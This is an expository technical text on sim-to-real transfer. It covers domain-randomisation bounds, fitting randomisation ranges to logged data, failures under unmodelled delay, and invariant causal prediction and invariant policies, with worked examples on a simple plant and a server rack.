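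The plant above shows what memory adds if the range of $b$ widens to run from 0.1 to 1.5. A fixed rule $u=-kx$ is stable only when $bk$ lies between 0.2 and 2.2. The weakest actuator therefore needs $k$ above 2, while the strongest needs $k$ below 1.47, and no fixed $k$ satisfies both. A policy with memory can work out $b$ from a single step:

$$b=\frac{x(t+1)-1.2\,x(t)}{u(t)}$$

If the controller starts at $x=1$, tries $u=-1$ and observes $x=1.1$, it can infer that $b=0.1$. It then applies $u=-13.2$, which brings the deviation to zero. With noisy measurements it would need more steps. Chen and colleagues note that developers often use recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next and can learn to make such inferences without an explicit formula.

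### How the loss grows with the length of the run

Chen and colleagues measure transfer by the return that the policy loses in reality compared with the best policy for the real system:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*_{\text{real}})-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

Both terms in the loss refer to the real system, unlike in the performance gap. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a run lasts $H$ steps, so the loss can't exceed $H$. The main results also assume that, from any state, some policy reaches any other state in at most $D$ steps on average. Training uses no data from the real system.

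| Simulated set | Travel time | Loss as $H$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many systems, clearly separated | Bounded | At most of order $\log^3 H$ |
| Finitely many systems | Bounded | At most about $\sqrt{H}$ |
| Infinitely many, with enough of them close to the real one | Bounded | At most about $\sqrt{H}$ for simple families |
| Infinitely many, without this condition | Bounded | Can be of order $H$ |
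| Any | Unbounded | Can be of order $H$ |

"Separated" means that for any two systems there is at least one state and action after which their next-state distributions differ by some minimum amount. A policy can then test which system it is in by going to such a state, trying the action repeatedly, and eliminating the systems that don't fit the results. It then acts optimally for the one that remains. The reward lost to testing hardly grows with the length of the run.

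The policy that domain randomisation produces need not follow this plan, but its average return over the $M$ simulated systems is at least as high as that of any policy that does. If the testing policy loses at most $C$ in every system, the domain-randomised policy's average loss is also at most $C$. Losses cannot be negative, so its loss in any one system, including the real one, is at most $MC$.

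When two systems are nearly identical, the policy may never learn which one it is controlling. For this case, Chen and colleagues replace the testing policy with an exploration algorithm whose loss grows roughly as $\sqrt{H}$, so the loss per step still tends to zero. They also prove that no policy can improve on this rate in general, however it uses its memory.

These results concern growth rates, and the bounds themselves can be very loose. For finitely many systems without separation, the bound is $D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$ times an unspecified constant. With $M=10$ systems, $D=10$ and the constant set to 1, the bound falls below the trivial limit $H$ only after about 1.7 million steps, or more than nine hours for a robot that receives 50 commands per second.

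The condition on travel time excludes irreversible mistakes. For example, the first action in two simulators might lead to one of two rooms that the robot can never leave. One room gives a reward at every step and the other gives none, and the simulators differ only in which room gives the reward. The policy must choose a room before it can learn which simulator it is in, so in at least one of them it loses at least half of the possible reward on average. Chen and colleagues defend the condition with the example of a robot arm, which can return to any position in a short time, but a crashed drone or an arm with a stripped gear can't.

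The theorems also assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return, which is hard to guarantee even for linear plants. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) presents an algorithm that keeps the sampled plants stable and lowers their average cost at every iteration. But the algorithm is proven to converge to the best controller only under an extra condition on the shape of the cost function. Without that condition, it is guaranteed only to converge, along a subsequence of iterations, to points where the cost is locally flat.

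### Fitting the ranges to logged data

Developers seldom choose ranges blindly. Chen and colleagues describe the usual practice as building a simulator close to the real system, calibrating it, and then randomising around the result. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, study a formal version of this practice that fits the sampling distribution to a log. They restrict it to a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and choose the pair that makes the $n$ recorded transitions most probable:

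$$\max_{\mu,\Sigma}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)}\left[P_\theta(s'_i\mid s_i,a_i)\right]$$

Training then proceeds as before, with parameters drawn from the fitted distribution.

As the log grows, the fitted mean converges to the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero, under four main conditions:

- The probabilities of the next state are bounded and change continuously with the parameters.
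- The search covers a bounded region that contains the true values.
- Every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every candidate distribution, although a weaker version lets very low probabilities occur rarely.
- No other candidate distribution reproduces the real system's transition probabilities.

Hard contacts can still satisfy the first condition. Moving a foot by a millimetre may make the next state jump, but Fickinger and colleagues argue that a small change in the foot's mass or friction typically changes the next state only slightly. The fourth condition is harder to meet. If only the ratio of motor strength to mass affects the motion, no log can determine the two values separately. The proof also assumes that the recorded transitions are independent draws, but successive transitions in one run depend on each other.

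When the log covers only some states and actions, the fit converges to the set of parameter distributions that explain the logged data equally well. For example, records from a dry floor don't determine the friction of a wet one, however many there are.

Fitting reduces the bounds because it gives the real system more weight. Under uniform sampling over $M$ systems, the real one has weight $1/M$, which is why the loss could be as large as $MC$. If fitting to a log raises that weight to $\alpha$, the same argument gives a bound of $C/\alpha$, which is at most $2C$ once the real system has half the weight. For separated systems, the bound falls from order $M^3\log(MH)$ to $M^2\log(MH)$. The first figure already includes a tightening of the original proof by Fickinger and colleagues. For systems without separation, the bound falls from $\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$ to $\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$. Both worst-case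 bounds improve by a factor of up to $M$, but the actual loss may improve by less.

As the log grows towards infinite length, the distribution's spread shrinks to zero and the method becomes system identification. With a short log, the distribution may narrow while its mean is still wrong, and the policy would then have neither accurate parameters nor varied training. Fickinger and colleagues therefore add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the distribution spreads. They tested it on a simulated robot arm lifting an object, with four unknown masses. With 20 recorded runs, the combined error in the masses was 6.19 kg for an existing method and 1.44 kg for the version with the bonus. With 40 runs, the errors were 3.35 and 2.28 kg.

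The experiment is weak evidence for transfer because it measured errors in mass, not the return of a policy, and the "real" system was also a simulation. Every search range was also centred on the true mass, so taking the midpoints would have given an error of zero.

### When the real system is outside the set

The theorems of Chen and colleagues, like the consistency results for fitted ranges, require the real system to be one of the simulated ones. The one-variable plant shows how much this requirement matters. With $b$ between 0.5 and 1.5 and the command $u=-1.2x$, the deviation is multiplied at each step by $1.2-1.2b$, which runs from 0.6 at $b=0.5$ to $-0.6$ at $b=1.5$. Every trained case is therefore stable, and the deviation shrinks by at least 40 per cent per step.

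Suppose the real actuator has $b=0.1$. Each step then multiplies the deviation by $1.2-0.12=1.08$, so it doubles about every nine steps. This is an unanticipated shift of grade one, defined earlier as a known factor outside its trained range.

Now suppose that $b$ is exactly 1, the middle of the range, where the simulated controller works perfectly. The only difference is that each command takes effect one step late, which nobody modelled. The deviation then follows

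$$x(t+1)=1.2\,x(t)-1.2\,x(t-1)$$

Solutions of the form $z^t$ must satisfy $z^2-1.2z+1.2=0$. The roots are $0.6\pm0.917i$, with modulus $\sqrt{1.2}\approx1.095$. Because this exceeds 1, the deviation swings from side to side and doubles in size about every eight steps. With the delay, the controller is stable only for $b$ between 0.17 and 0.83, which covers a third of the trained range.

No value of $b$ reproduces the delay, because in every simulator the next deviation depends on the present deviation and the present command, whereas in the delayed plant it depends on the previous command. Randomising $b$ more widely would therefore not train the policy to handle the delay.

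Aljalbout and colleagues similarly separate errors in a simulator's parameters from errors in its equations. Randomising masses and frictions addresses the first kind. The second kind includes omitted physical effects and the approximation of continuous motion by discrete time steps. The small errors from each step can accumulate over a long task. Simulators also tend to replace the irregularities of real ground, such as gravel, with simple random noise. Real irregularities are correlated in space and time, and varying the strength of the noise does not reproduce that correlation.

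Fickinger and colleagues give one bound for a real system outside the set. It treats the fitted distribution as a single averaged simulator and adds a penalty to the policy's loss there:

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\text{Gap}_{\text{fitted}}(\pi)+2H^2\Delta$$

As before, $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the two systems in the probability of any event at the next step. (The theorem has a factor of 4, but the proof yields 2.) For a run of 100 steps, the penalty reaches the trivial limit of 100 when $\Delta$ is only 0.005. More logged data can reduce the penalty only as far as the best match that the simulator's equations allow. In the noiseless plant with the delay, the simulated and real next states are usually certain to differ, so $\Delta=1$ and the bound rules nothing out.

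Small errors in the equations matter most when the policy has to respect a limit. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs a problem that limits some harm, such as the expected number of collisions. The policy with the highest reward in the simulators exceeds this limit in reality, however close each simulator is to the real system and whatever sampling distribution is used. The only safy policy takes a different first action, which domain randomisation alone never selects. In such an example, the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit must become small as the simulators approach reality. The result is therefore mainly an argument for a safety margin, since a policy trained to go right up to the limit has no allowance for error.

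### The price of wide ranges

Widening the ranges and adding factors such as delay brings more real systems into the simulated set, but a policy that has to work in all of them may work less well in each. In the one-variable plant, a fixed rule is stable with and without the delay, for every $b$ from 0.5 to 1.5, only if $k$ is between 0.4 and 0.67. Guarding against the delay in this way slows the response if the real plant has no delay. With $k=0.55$, the deviation of an undelayed plant with a weak actuator shrinks by only 7.5 per cent per step, compared with 40 per cent for the original controller.

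Wider ranges also weaken the guarantee that covers infinitely many systems, because its main term is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one. If the draws are uniform, doubling the ranges of ten independent parameters divides this probability by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. Training also becomes harder, because the learner sees fewer episodes near any given setting and must reconcile conflicting demands in one policy.

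Memory can recover some of the lost performance. If $b=1$ is known and the policy has identified the delay, it can use its last command to predict the next deviation, $1.2x(t)+u(t-1)$. If it then sets the new command to $-1.2$ times that prediction, the deviation is zero two steps later. Robot developers use the same idea when they train networks to infer physical parameters from recent motion. Some also widen the randomisation ranges automatically as the policy improves. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer In Continuous Domain With Partial Observations* extends the theory to linear plants with continuous states and incomplete, noisy measurements. In that setting, training against adverse simulated conditions can produce a policy competitive with the best one for the real system.

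Inference of this kind is reliable only when training included the relevant possibilities. Suppose a policy estimates $b$ after each step, limits the estimate to the trained range of 0.5 to 1.5, and then applies $u=-1.2x/b$. It starts at $x=1$ with an estimate of $b=1$, in the plant with the unmodelled delay. The first command has no immediate effect, so the estimate falls to 0.5, the lowest value allowed, which doubles the response to a given deviation. After three steps the deviation is $-2.59$, compared with $-1.15$ under the fixed rule $u=-1.2x$.

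## Invariant causal prediction and invariant policies

The guarantees for logged data assume that the plant does not change, and those for randomised simulators assume that the real system is among the simulated ones or close to them. Research on invariance instead uses records from several environments, such as different plants or seasons, each labelled with its environment. If a relation stayed the same across these environments while the rest of the data varied, a developer has some reason to expect it to hold in a new one. Causal theory explains which relations stay the same across environments, and under what conditions.

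### Why direct causes give stable predictions

A structural causal model lists, for each variable, a function that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term. Consider a rack of servers in a data centre:

$$X_1 := N_1,\qquad Y := 2X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2 := Y+N_2$$

Here $X_1$ is the heat load, $Y$ is the rack temperature and $X_2$ is the reading of a sensor downstream in the exhaust air, each measured as a deviation from its average. The noise terms are independent, and $N_Y$ has variance 1. The sign $:=$ marks the direction of causation. A hotter rack raises the sensor reading, but warming the sensor with a hairdryer doesn't heat the rack.

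An intervention replaces some of these functions and leaves the others unchanged. For example, operators may hold the heat load at a fixed value, or the sensor may age and become noisier. Neither change affects the function for $Y$, so the rack temperature is still twice the load plus noise of variance 1. But the relation between the temperature and the sensor reading can change, because it depends on the sensor's noise and on how much the load varies.

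Indirect causes are less reliable than direct ones. The number of computing jobs affects the rack temperature indirectly, through the heat each job adds. If the operators install chips that need half the energy per job, the temperature rise per job changes, but the rise per unit of heat doesn't.

### Testing every set of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this property into a method for finding causes. They assume that some set $S^*$ of features satisfies, in every environment $e$,

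$$Y^e=\mu+\sum_{k\in S^*}\beta_k X^e_k+\varepsilon^e$$

where the noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of the features in $S^*$ and has the same distribution everywhere. The features may have any distribution. Nobody needs to know which variables an intervention changed, provided that it left the function for $Y$ alone. The direct causes of $Y$ then form such a set. The procedure has three steps:

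1. For every set of features, including the empty one, test whether a linear regression of $Y$ on that set has the same coefficients and the same residual distribution in all environments.
2. Keep the sets that the test doesn't reject at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5 per cent.
3. Return the features that belong to every set kept.

One version of the test fits the regression to all environments but one and checks whether its errors in the remaining environment are larger than chance would explain. A faster version fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its residuals between environments.

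If $\hat S$ is the set returned, the guarantee is

$$P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\;\ge\;1-\alpha$$

The guarantee holds because the test keeps the true set $S^*$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever it does, no feature outside $S^*$ can belong to every set kept. Twenty features give about a million sets to test, but the guarantee needs no correction for multiple testing because it depends only on the test of $S^*$. Computing time grows with the number of sets, so Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the sets or screening the features first.

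### The sensor downstream of the rack

Suppose that in environment A the load and the sensor noise both have variance 1, and that in environment B both have variance 4. With plenty of data, the tests give these results:

| Features | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5 | 17 | Rejected |
| $X_1$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Kept |
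| $X_2$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 3.24 | Rejected |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1 and 0.5 | 1.6 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Rejected |

Only the heat load passes, so the method returns $X_1$. When the regression includes both $X_1$ and the sensor, the sensor's coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.2 between environments because a noisier sensor gets less weight. When the sensor is the only predictor, its coefficient is almost the same in both environments, and only the change in residual variance rules it out.

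A developer with data from A alone would choose the predictor $X_1+0.5X_2$, which has a mean squared error of 0.5 there. In a third environment, where the sensor noise has variance 100, the error of this predictor is 25.25. The invariant predictor $2X_1$ has an error of 1 in all three environments. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average error over the pooled data, gives the sensor a weight of 2/7. The resulting predictor has an average error of 0.71 over A and B and an error of 8.67 in the third environment. Pooling therefore lowers the error in the third environment, but the error still grows without limit as the sensor noise increases.

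Ignoring the sensor can also make predictions worse. The pooled predictor is more accurate than the invariant one whenever the variance of the sensor noise is below 6, which includes both training environments. The sensor also helps if the rack itself changes. Suppose a blocked fan makes the temperature rise by 3 per unit of load instead of 2, with everything else as in A. The predictor $2X_1$ then has an error of 2, while $X_1+0.5X_2$ has an error of only 0.75, because the sensor registers the extra heat. An invariant predictor stays accurate when other parts of the system change, but it can lose accuracy when the mechanism that produces the outcome changes.

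### Why the answer may be empty

If the load had the same variance in A and B, the rack temperature would have the same distribution in both. The empty set would then pass the test alongside $X_1$, and since the two sets have no feature in common, the method would return nothing. It also returns nothing when all the data come from one environment. An empty answer satisfies the guarantee trivially, so the guarantee limits false claims but does not ensure any true ones. When data are plentiful, new environments can add features to those the method identifies but cannot remove any.

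For linear models with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the method can identify all direct causes if a separate intervention shifts each variable other than $Y$ or changes its variance. Fewer interventions often suffice. A single intervention on one direct cause can reveal all the others if each of them directly affects that cause and the coefficients don't cancel.

For a controller, the list of causes may be less useful than the sets of variables that passed the test. If $\{X_1,X_2\}$ and $\{X_1,X_3\}$ both pass, the method returns $X_1$, the variable they share, which may fail the test on its own. In the example with equal load variance, the method identifies no causes, yet $X_1$ passed and predicts the temperature with an error of 1 instead of 5. A developer who wants a predictor could choose the most accurate set that passed, but the coverage guarantee doesn't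 apply to that choice.

Hidden variables and feedback can both violate the assumptions. If a hidden variable affects $Y$ and one of its direct causes, the noise is no longer independent of the features. Peters and colleagues describe a weaker test that compares only the residual distributions, but it requires a much harder search for the coefficients. Their basic method also excludes causal loops that pass through the target. A log of hourly averages from a cooled rack would contain a loop, since the temperature sets the fan speed and the fan speed affects the temperature. Recording each time step separately removes the loop, because the fan speed affects the temperature at the next step.

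The same paper's strongest test of the method uses data on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 samples from unmodified strains and 1,479 from strains that each lacked one gene. Peters and colleagues treated the unmodified and altered strains as two environments. They held back the strains that lacked the supposed cause, then used them to check whether deleting that gene had an unusually large effect on the target gene. Six of the eight cause-and-effect pairs that the method found passed this check, compared with about 9 per cent of random guesses. Of the best eight pairs from each of four other methods, one or two passed.

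This is good evidence that the method's results are reliable, because the check used real interventions held out from the analysis. However, the method found few of the roughly nine million possible pairs. With a looser requirement on how well the model had to fit, it found 21 pairs, of which nine passed the check.

### Learned features

A test of every set is possible only if somebody has already divided the observation into meaningful variables. A camera image has thousands of pixels, and no single pixel is a cause of anything the controller needs to predict. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns the features instead. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, give its objective as

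$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e}R^e(w^\top\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w^\top\phi)\;\text{ for every } e$$

where $\phi$ maps the raw observation to features, $w$ is a vector of weights on those features, and $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. The constraint requires the same weights to be the best possible ones in each environment separately. In the rack example, no single pair of weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ is best in both A and B, so features that pass on both variables violate the constraint.

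Each candidate $\phi$ would require a separate optimisation in every environment, which is too slow for a neural network. The practical version replaces the constraint with a gradient penalty:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_{e}\left[R^e(\phi)+\lambda\left\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\,\phi)\big|_{w=1}\right\|^2\right]$$

Now $\phi$ outputs the prediction itself and $w$ is a single multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient is zero in an environment if slightly scaling the prediction up or down would not reduce the error there. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

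For the pooled predictor of the rack temperature, the gradient is $-0.24$ in A and $+0.24$ in B, so its predictions are slightly too small for A and too large for B. For the invariant predictor, $2X_1$, the gradient is zero in both. The pooled predictor has the lower summed error, 1.43 compared with 2, but the penalty outweighs this difference once $\lambda$ exceeds about 4.8.

The penalty imposes a weaker condition than the tests of Peters and colleagues. It is also zero for the predictor $X_2-X_1$, because the load and the sensor noise have equal variances within each environment. Large errors (2 in A and 8 in B) rule that predictor out here, but a zero penalty doesn't prove that a feature is causal. The next section explains later proofs that the method can fail.

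### Invariant states for a controller

Zhang and colleagues use the block Markov decision process to extend invariant prediction to control. Its hidden state has the same dynamics and rewards in all environments, and only the way the state produces an observation differs. Each observation must uniquely determine the hidden state. A robot filmed against walls of different colours is an example, provided that the image always shows the position of every joint and enough about the robot's motion to determine the state.

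They also consider a relaxed version in which irrelevant parts of the observation follow dynamics of their own. If $s$ is the hidden state and $\eta$ the irrelevant part, the two evolve as

$$p_e(s',\eta'\mid s,\eta,a)=p(s'\mid s,a)\;p_e(\eta'\mid s,\eta)$$

Only the second factor depends on the environment. The irrelevant part may respond to the state, as the downstream sensor responds to the rack, but it must not affect the state or the reward.

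The controller needs a summary of the observation that is sufficient to predict both the reward and the summary's own next value. This summary must include more than the direct causes of the reward. In CartPole, a standard simulated task in which a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the reward at each step. Predicting the return also requires both velocities, because they determine where the cart and the pole will be next. Similarly, comfort in the heated house may depend only on the air temperature, but the summary also needs the wall temperature, because cold walls will cool the air an hour later.

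The summary must therefore include all the reward's ancestors, meaning its direct causes, their direct causes, and so on. For linear systems, Zhang and colleagues find them by running invariant causal prediction repeatedly. They search first for causes of the reward, then for causes of each variable found, and stop when no new variables appear. With $n$ variables, each run uses the level $\alpha/n$, so the chance of an error in the whole search stays below $\alpha$.

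Whether this method works depends on which variables differ between environments. The proof that the reward's ancestors form a valid summary assumes that no intervention acts on them, because that would change the hidden dynamics. But if the ancestors don't vary, the reward may have the same distribution in every environment. The empty set then passes the invariance test and the search returns no variables, as in the racks with equal load variance. The ancestors may still vary if, for example, different policies collected the logs. In their own linear experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the noise in all three variables, including the two that the method kept.

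For a learned summary $\phi$, they bound the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$:

$$\left|Q^\pi(x,a)-\bar Q^\pi(\phi(x),a)\right|\;\le\;\frac{J_R+\gamma L J_D}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the true value of action $a$ after observation $x$, and $\bar Q^\pi$ is its value in the learned model. $J_R$ is the model's largest error in predicting the reward, and $J_D$ is its largest error in predicting the next summary, measured as a distance between distributions. $L$ limits how fast the value changes with the summary. With $\gamma=0.99$, $L=1$ and both errors at 0.01, the value may be wrong by up to about 2. For comparison, the return can reach 100 if rewards are at most 1 per step.

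Zhang and colleagues point out that estimating these errors depends on the total number of samples rather than the number of environments, which is usually small. However, the bound uses the largest error over all observations, including those from environments never visited in training, so more samples from two training environments cannot by themselves limit the error in a third. The bound shows how model errors accumulate in the value, but applying the result to new environments relies on the assumption of a shared hidden state.

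For images, Zhang and colleagues train one network to extract the shared state and another to extract features specific to each environment. A decoder reconstructs the next image from predictions of both. They also train a classifier to identify the environment from the shared state alone, and train the first network to make the classifier as uncertain as possible.

They tested the two methods in four simulated settings:

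- In the linear system with three variables, the method discarded the irrelevant one. Its predictions had no additional error when that variable took new values, while the error of an ordinary regression grew without limit.
- For a simulated running robot called Cheetah, they trained on two background colours and tested on two others. The method predicted the dynamics more accurately than a model trained on the pooled data or one trained with invariant risk minimisation, which they found difficult to tune.
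- In an imitation task with the same robot, they trained on two camera angles and tested on a third. The error in the predicted actions rose at the new angle, though more slowly than for the baselines.
- In a task where a cart must swing up a pole, they added a misleading variable equal to one of the true state variables times 1 or 2 in training and times 3 in the test. They also added noise to the true variable, so that the misleading one was the more accurate of the two. Their method had a smaller gap between training and test returns than pooled training or invariant risk minimisation.

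The last result should be read with caution because a policy that does badly in both conditions can also have a small gap. In all four settings, the test changed a factor that had differed between the training environments. The experiments therefore support the claim that variation in training can teach a network which factors to ignore, but they don't cover factors that stayed constant throughout training. Zhang and colleagues show with a counterexample that such a factor can remain in the summary and make it invalid when the factor changes.

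### Invariant policies from logged decisions

*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) gives stronger guarantees in a simpler setting, the contextual bandit. In each round the learner observes some features, chooses one of a finite number of actions and receives a reward. Its action has no influence on later features, so a bandit has no state dynamics and errors can't compound as they do in a controlled plant.

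Their main example has a hidden variable $U$, two observed features and two actions:

$$X_1:=c_e U+N_1,\qquad X_2:=m_e+N_2,\qquad R:=\begin{cases}b_0X_2+U+N_R & \text{for action 0}\\ b_1X_2-U+N_R & \text{for action 1}\end{cases}$$

$c_e$ and $m_e$ depend on the environment. Action 0 is better when $U$ is high, so a learner trained where $c_e=1$ will treat a high $X_1$ as evidence for action 0. In an environment with $c_e=-1$, a high $X_1$ is evidence against action 0. Suppose that $b_0=b_1$, $m_e=0$, and $U$ and the noise terms have variance 1. A policy that chooses action 0 whenever $X_1$ is positive then has an average reward per round of 0.56 when $c_e=1$ and $-0.56$ when $c_e=-1$. A policy that ignores $X_1$ has an average reward of zero in both environments.

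Such failures occur in this setting only if the log omits a relevant variable. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that pooling the data and using every feature is optimal when the observed features account for all the differences in reward between environments. Pooling failed in the rack example, even though every variable was on record, because the downstream sensor is an effect of the outcome being predicted. In a bandit, the learner sees the features before the reward exists, so none of them can be an effect of it, and a misleading feature must be connected to the reward through an unrecorded variable.

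Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that the logged policy chose actions using only recorded features, so their hidden variable can influence the actions only through those features. This rules out the kind of hidden confounding in the wood-stove example.

They judge a policy by its expected reward in the worst environment, and call a set of features invariant if the reward depends on it in the same way everywhere under policies that use only that set. In the example, $X_2$ forms such a set and $X_1$ doesn't. Two guarantees follow for the invariant policy with the highest training reward:

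- In every environment, including new ones, it earns at least as much on average as any policy that always takes the same action.
- Its worst-case reward is the highest of any policy, if every hidden variable directly affects the reward and the possible environments are varied enough. For each environment there must be another with the same distribution of observed features, in which the misleading features carry no information about the hidden variables.

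Without the last condition, ignoring $X_1$ can be a mistake. If $c_e$ always stayed between 0.5 and 1 in the numerical example, the policy that uses $X_1$ would earn between 0.36 and 0.56 per round in every environment, while the invariant policy would still earn zero. Both guarantees also assume that the invariance extends to the new environments and that every environment covers the full range of feature values, so they don't apply when a feature moves outside its range in training.

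Finding the invariant sets from a log raises a problem that ordinary prediction doesn't have. If the old policy used $X_1$, its actions depended on $X_1$ and through it on the environment. The relation between $X_2$ and the logged reward then differs between environments, even though it would be stable under a policy that used only $X_2$. A direct test on the log would therefore wrongly reject $X_2$.

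Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore resample the log so that it resembles data from a policy that uses only the features under test. Each record receives the weight

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{test}}(a\mid x_S)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)}$$

where $x_S$ contains the features under test. If the test policy takes each action with probability 0.5, a record of an action that the old policy took with probability 0.2 has weight 2.5, and one with probability 0.8 has weight 0.625. The program draws a new sample in which heavily weighted records are more likely to appear, and then compares the residuals between environments as before. The old policy must have given every action some positive probability, since no weight can replace a record that doesn't exist. Among the sets that pass, the algorithm picks the one whose best policy has the highest estimated reward.

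In a simulation of the example with 10,000 records, they trained one policy on only the invariant feature, $X_2$, and another on both features. They then tested both policies in new environments increasingly far from the training ones and measured how much reward each lost compared with the best policy for that environment. The worst-case loss stayed within a limit for the $X_2$ policy but not for the other, whether they trained on two environments or six. The researchers specified the invariant feature in advance, so the experiment tests how much it helps to know the invariant set, but not whether the set can be found from data.

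Saengkyongam and colleagues also apply the framework to warfarin, an anticoagulant whose correct dose varies between patients. The action is the dose, the features are the patient's recorded characteristics, the hidden variables are genetic factors, and the environment is approximately the continent where the data come from. A characteristic that indicates a certain gene variant on one continent may not do so on another, so a dosing rule that relies on it could fail there.

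### When only the effect of an action is stable

The reward itself may change between environments while the advantage of one action over another stays the same. Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, use this possibility to weaken the requirement. In their example the environment $e$ is either 1 or $-1$, the treatment $T$ is either 0 or 1, and

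$$X:=eU+N_X,\qquad Y:=2e+X+U+T(1+X)+N_Y$$

The term $2e$ shifts the outcome directly, so neither $X$ nor the empty set gives a stable prediction of $Y$. But treatment changes the expected outcome by $1+X$ in both environments. Treating whenever $X$ exceeds $-1$ is therefore the best policy based on $X$ in both, and applying it doesn't require knowing the level of the outcome.

A set $S$ of features is effect-invariant if the difference

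$$\tau_e^S(x,t)=\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid X_S=x,\text{ treatment }t]-\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid X_S=x,\text{ treatment }t_0]$$

is the same in every environment, where $t_0$ is any fixed baseline treatment. On one simulated sample from the example, the test for full invariance gave a p-value of 0.01 and the test for effect-invariance gave 0.64. The first result is evidence against full invariance. The second means only that the sample contained no evidence against effect-invariance, although here the equations confirm that it holds.

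The weaker condition still supports zero-shot guarantees like those for full invariance. Under suitable assumptions, the best effect-invariant policy does better in new environments than the best policy that uses no features, and it has the best worst-case reward if the environments are varied enough. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that their generalisation results do not follow from the still weaker condition that the same treatment is best in every environment.

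They tested the method in what they describe as a semi-real-world study of mobile health interventions. A policy based on an effect-invariant set generalised better to new environments than one using all available features. This study is closer to practice than the simulated example, but they still model treatment as a bandit problem, in which one treatment does not affect the patient's later state.

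Effect-invariance of the plant doesn't imply effect-invariance of the reward. Suppose a boiler always warms a room by 3 °C, and the reward is minus the squared distance from a target of 21 °C. In a room at 18 °C, turning on the boiler raises the reward from $-9$ to 0. If a wood stove has already warmed the room to 21 °C, the boiler still adds 3 °C but lowers the reward from 0 to $-9$. A policy that observes the room temperature can handle both cases, but one that observes only the outdoor temperature can't.

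## What the training environments must contain

Invariance methods compare environments, so they can reject a misleading cue only if its relation to the outcome varied across the training environments. Whether an invariant predictor works in a new plant or season therefore depends on which environments the developer recorded and how they differed.

### Five assumptions

The server rack example from the previous section shows how each assumption can fail. The heat load $X_1$ causes the rack temperature $Y$, and the downstream sensor $X_2$ responds to $Y$. The load and all noise terms have variance 1 unless otherwise stated.

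1. Somebody has labelled the environments. Suppose a technician fits a noisier sensor in March and nobody logs the date. A developer who splits the log at random gets two halves with the same distribution, so every set of features should pass the invariance test.
2. The environments differ in the features that mislead. Suppose the load has variance 1 in hall A and 4 in hall B, but the sensor noise is the same in both. The regression on load and sensor then has the same coefficients and the same residual variance, 0.5, in both halls, so it passes. A developer who picks the most accurate passing set will include the sensor and get the same predictor that failed in the previous section when the sensor became noisier.
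3. No difference between environments acts directly on the mechanism that produces the outcome. If a blocked fan in hall B makes the temperature rise by 3 per unit of load instead of 2, even the true cause fails the test.
4. The environments overlap in the feature values they contain. Suppose the racks in hall A always draw 1 to 3 kW and those in hall B 5 to 7 kW. A flexible network can recognise the hall from the load and apply a separate rule in each. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that for common loss functions, invariance only means equal average outcomes at feature values that occur in both environments. Here any set that includes the load has no such values, so it passes automatically.
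5. Relations that held in every training environment also hold in use. Suppose the operators run a second chiller in any season with an average outdoor temperature above 25 °C, and the log covers only cooler seasons. The relation between load and temperature passes every test and then fails in the first hot summer.

More environments don't necessarily help with the last problem. Kamath and colleagues describe each environment by a parameter, which could be the average outdoor temperature. If the data's probabilities merely change continuously with this parameter, a relation can hold throughout a quarter of the parameter's range and fail elsewhere. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter, their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. Almost any two training environments are then enough to identify every invariant predictor, provided the features and outcomes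 take finitely many values. A chiller that starts at a threshold makes the probabilities non-analytic, so this result no longer applies.

### Mixtures and the worst environment

One way to prepare for new environments is to assume that they will be mixtures of the old ones. A mixture has the distribution

$$p_\lambda=\sum_e\lambda_e\,p_e,\qquad \lambda_e\ge0,\qquad \sum_e\lambda_e=1$$

With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, 30 per cent of the records come from hall A and 70 per cent from hall B. A predictor's risk (its average error) on the mixture is the average of its risks in the two halls, using the same weights. If its risk is 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B, its risk on this mixture is 0.48, and its risk on any mixture of the two is at most 0.6.

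Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) picks the predictor with the lowest risk on its worst mixture of the training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, show that this is equivalent to minimising risk on the worst single environment, because a mixture's risk is a weighted average of the environments' risks, which can't exceed the largest of them.

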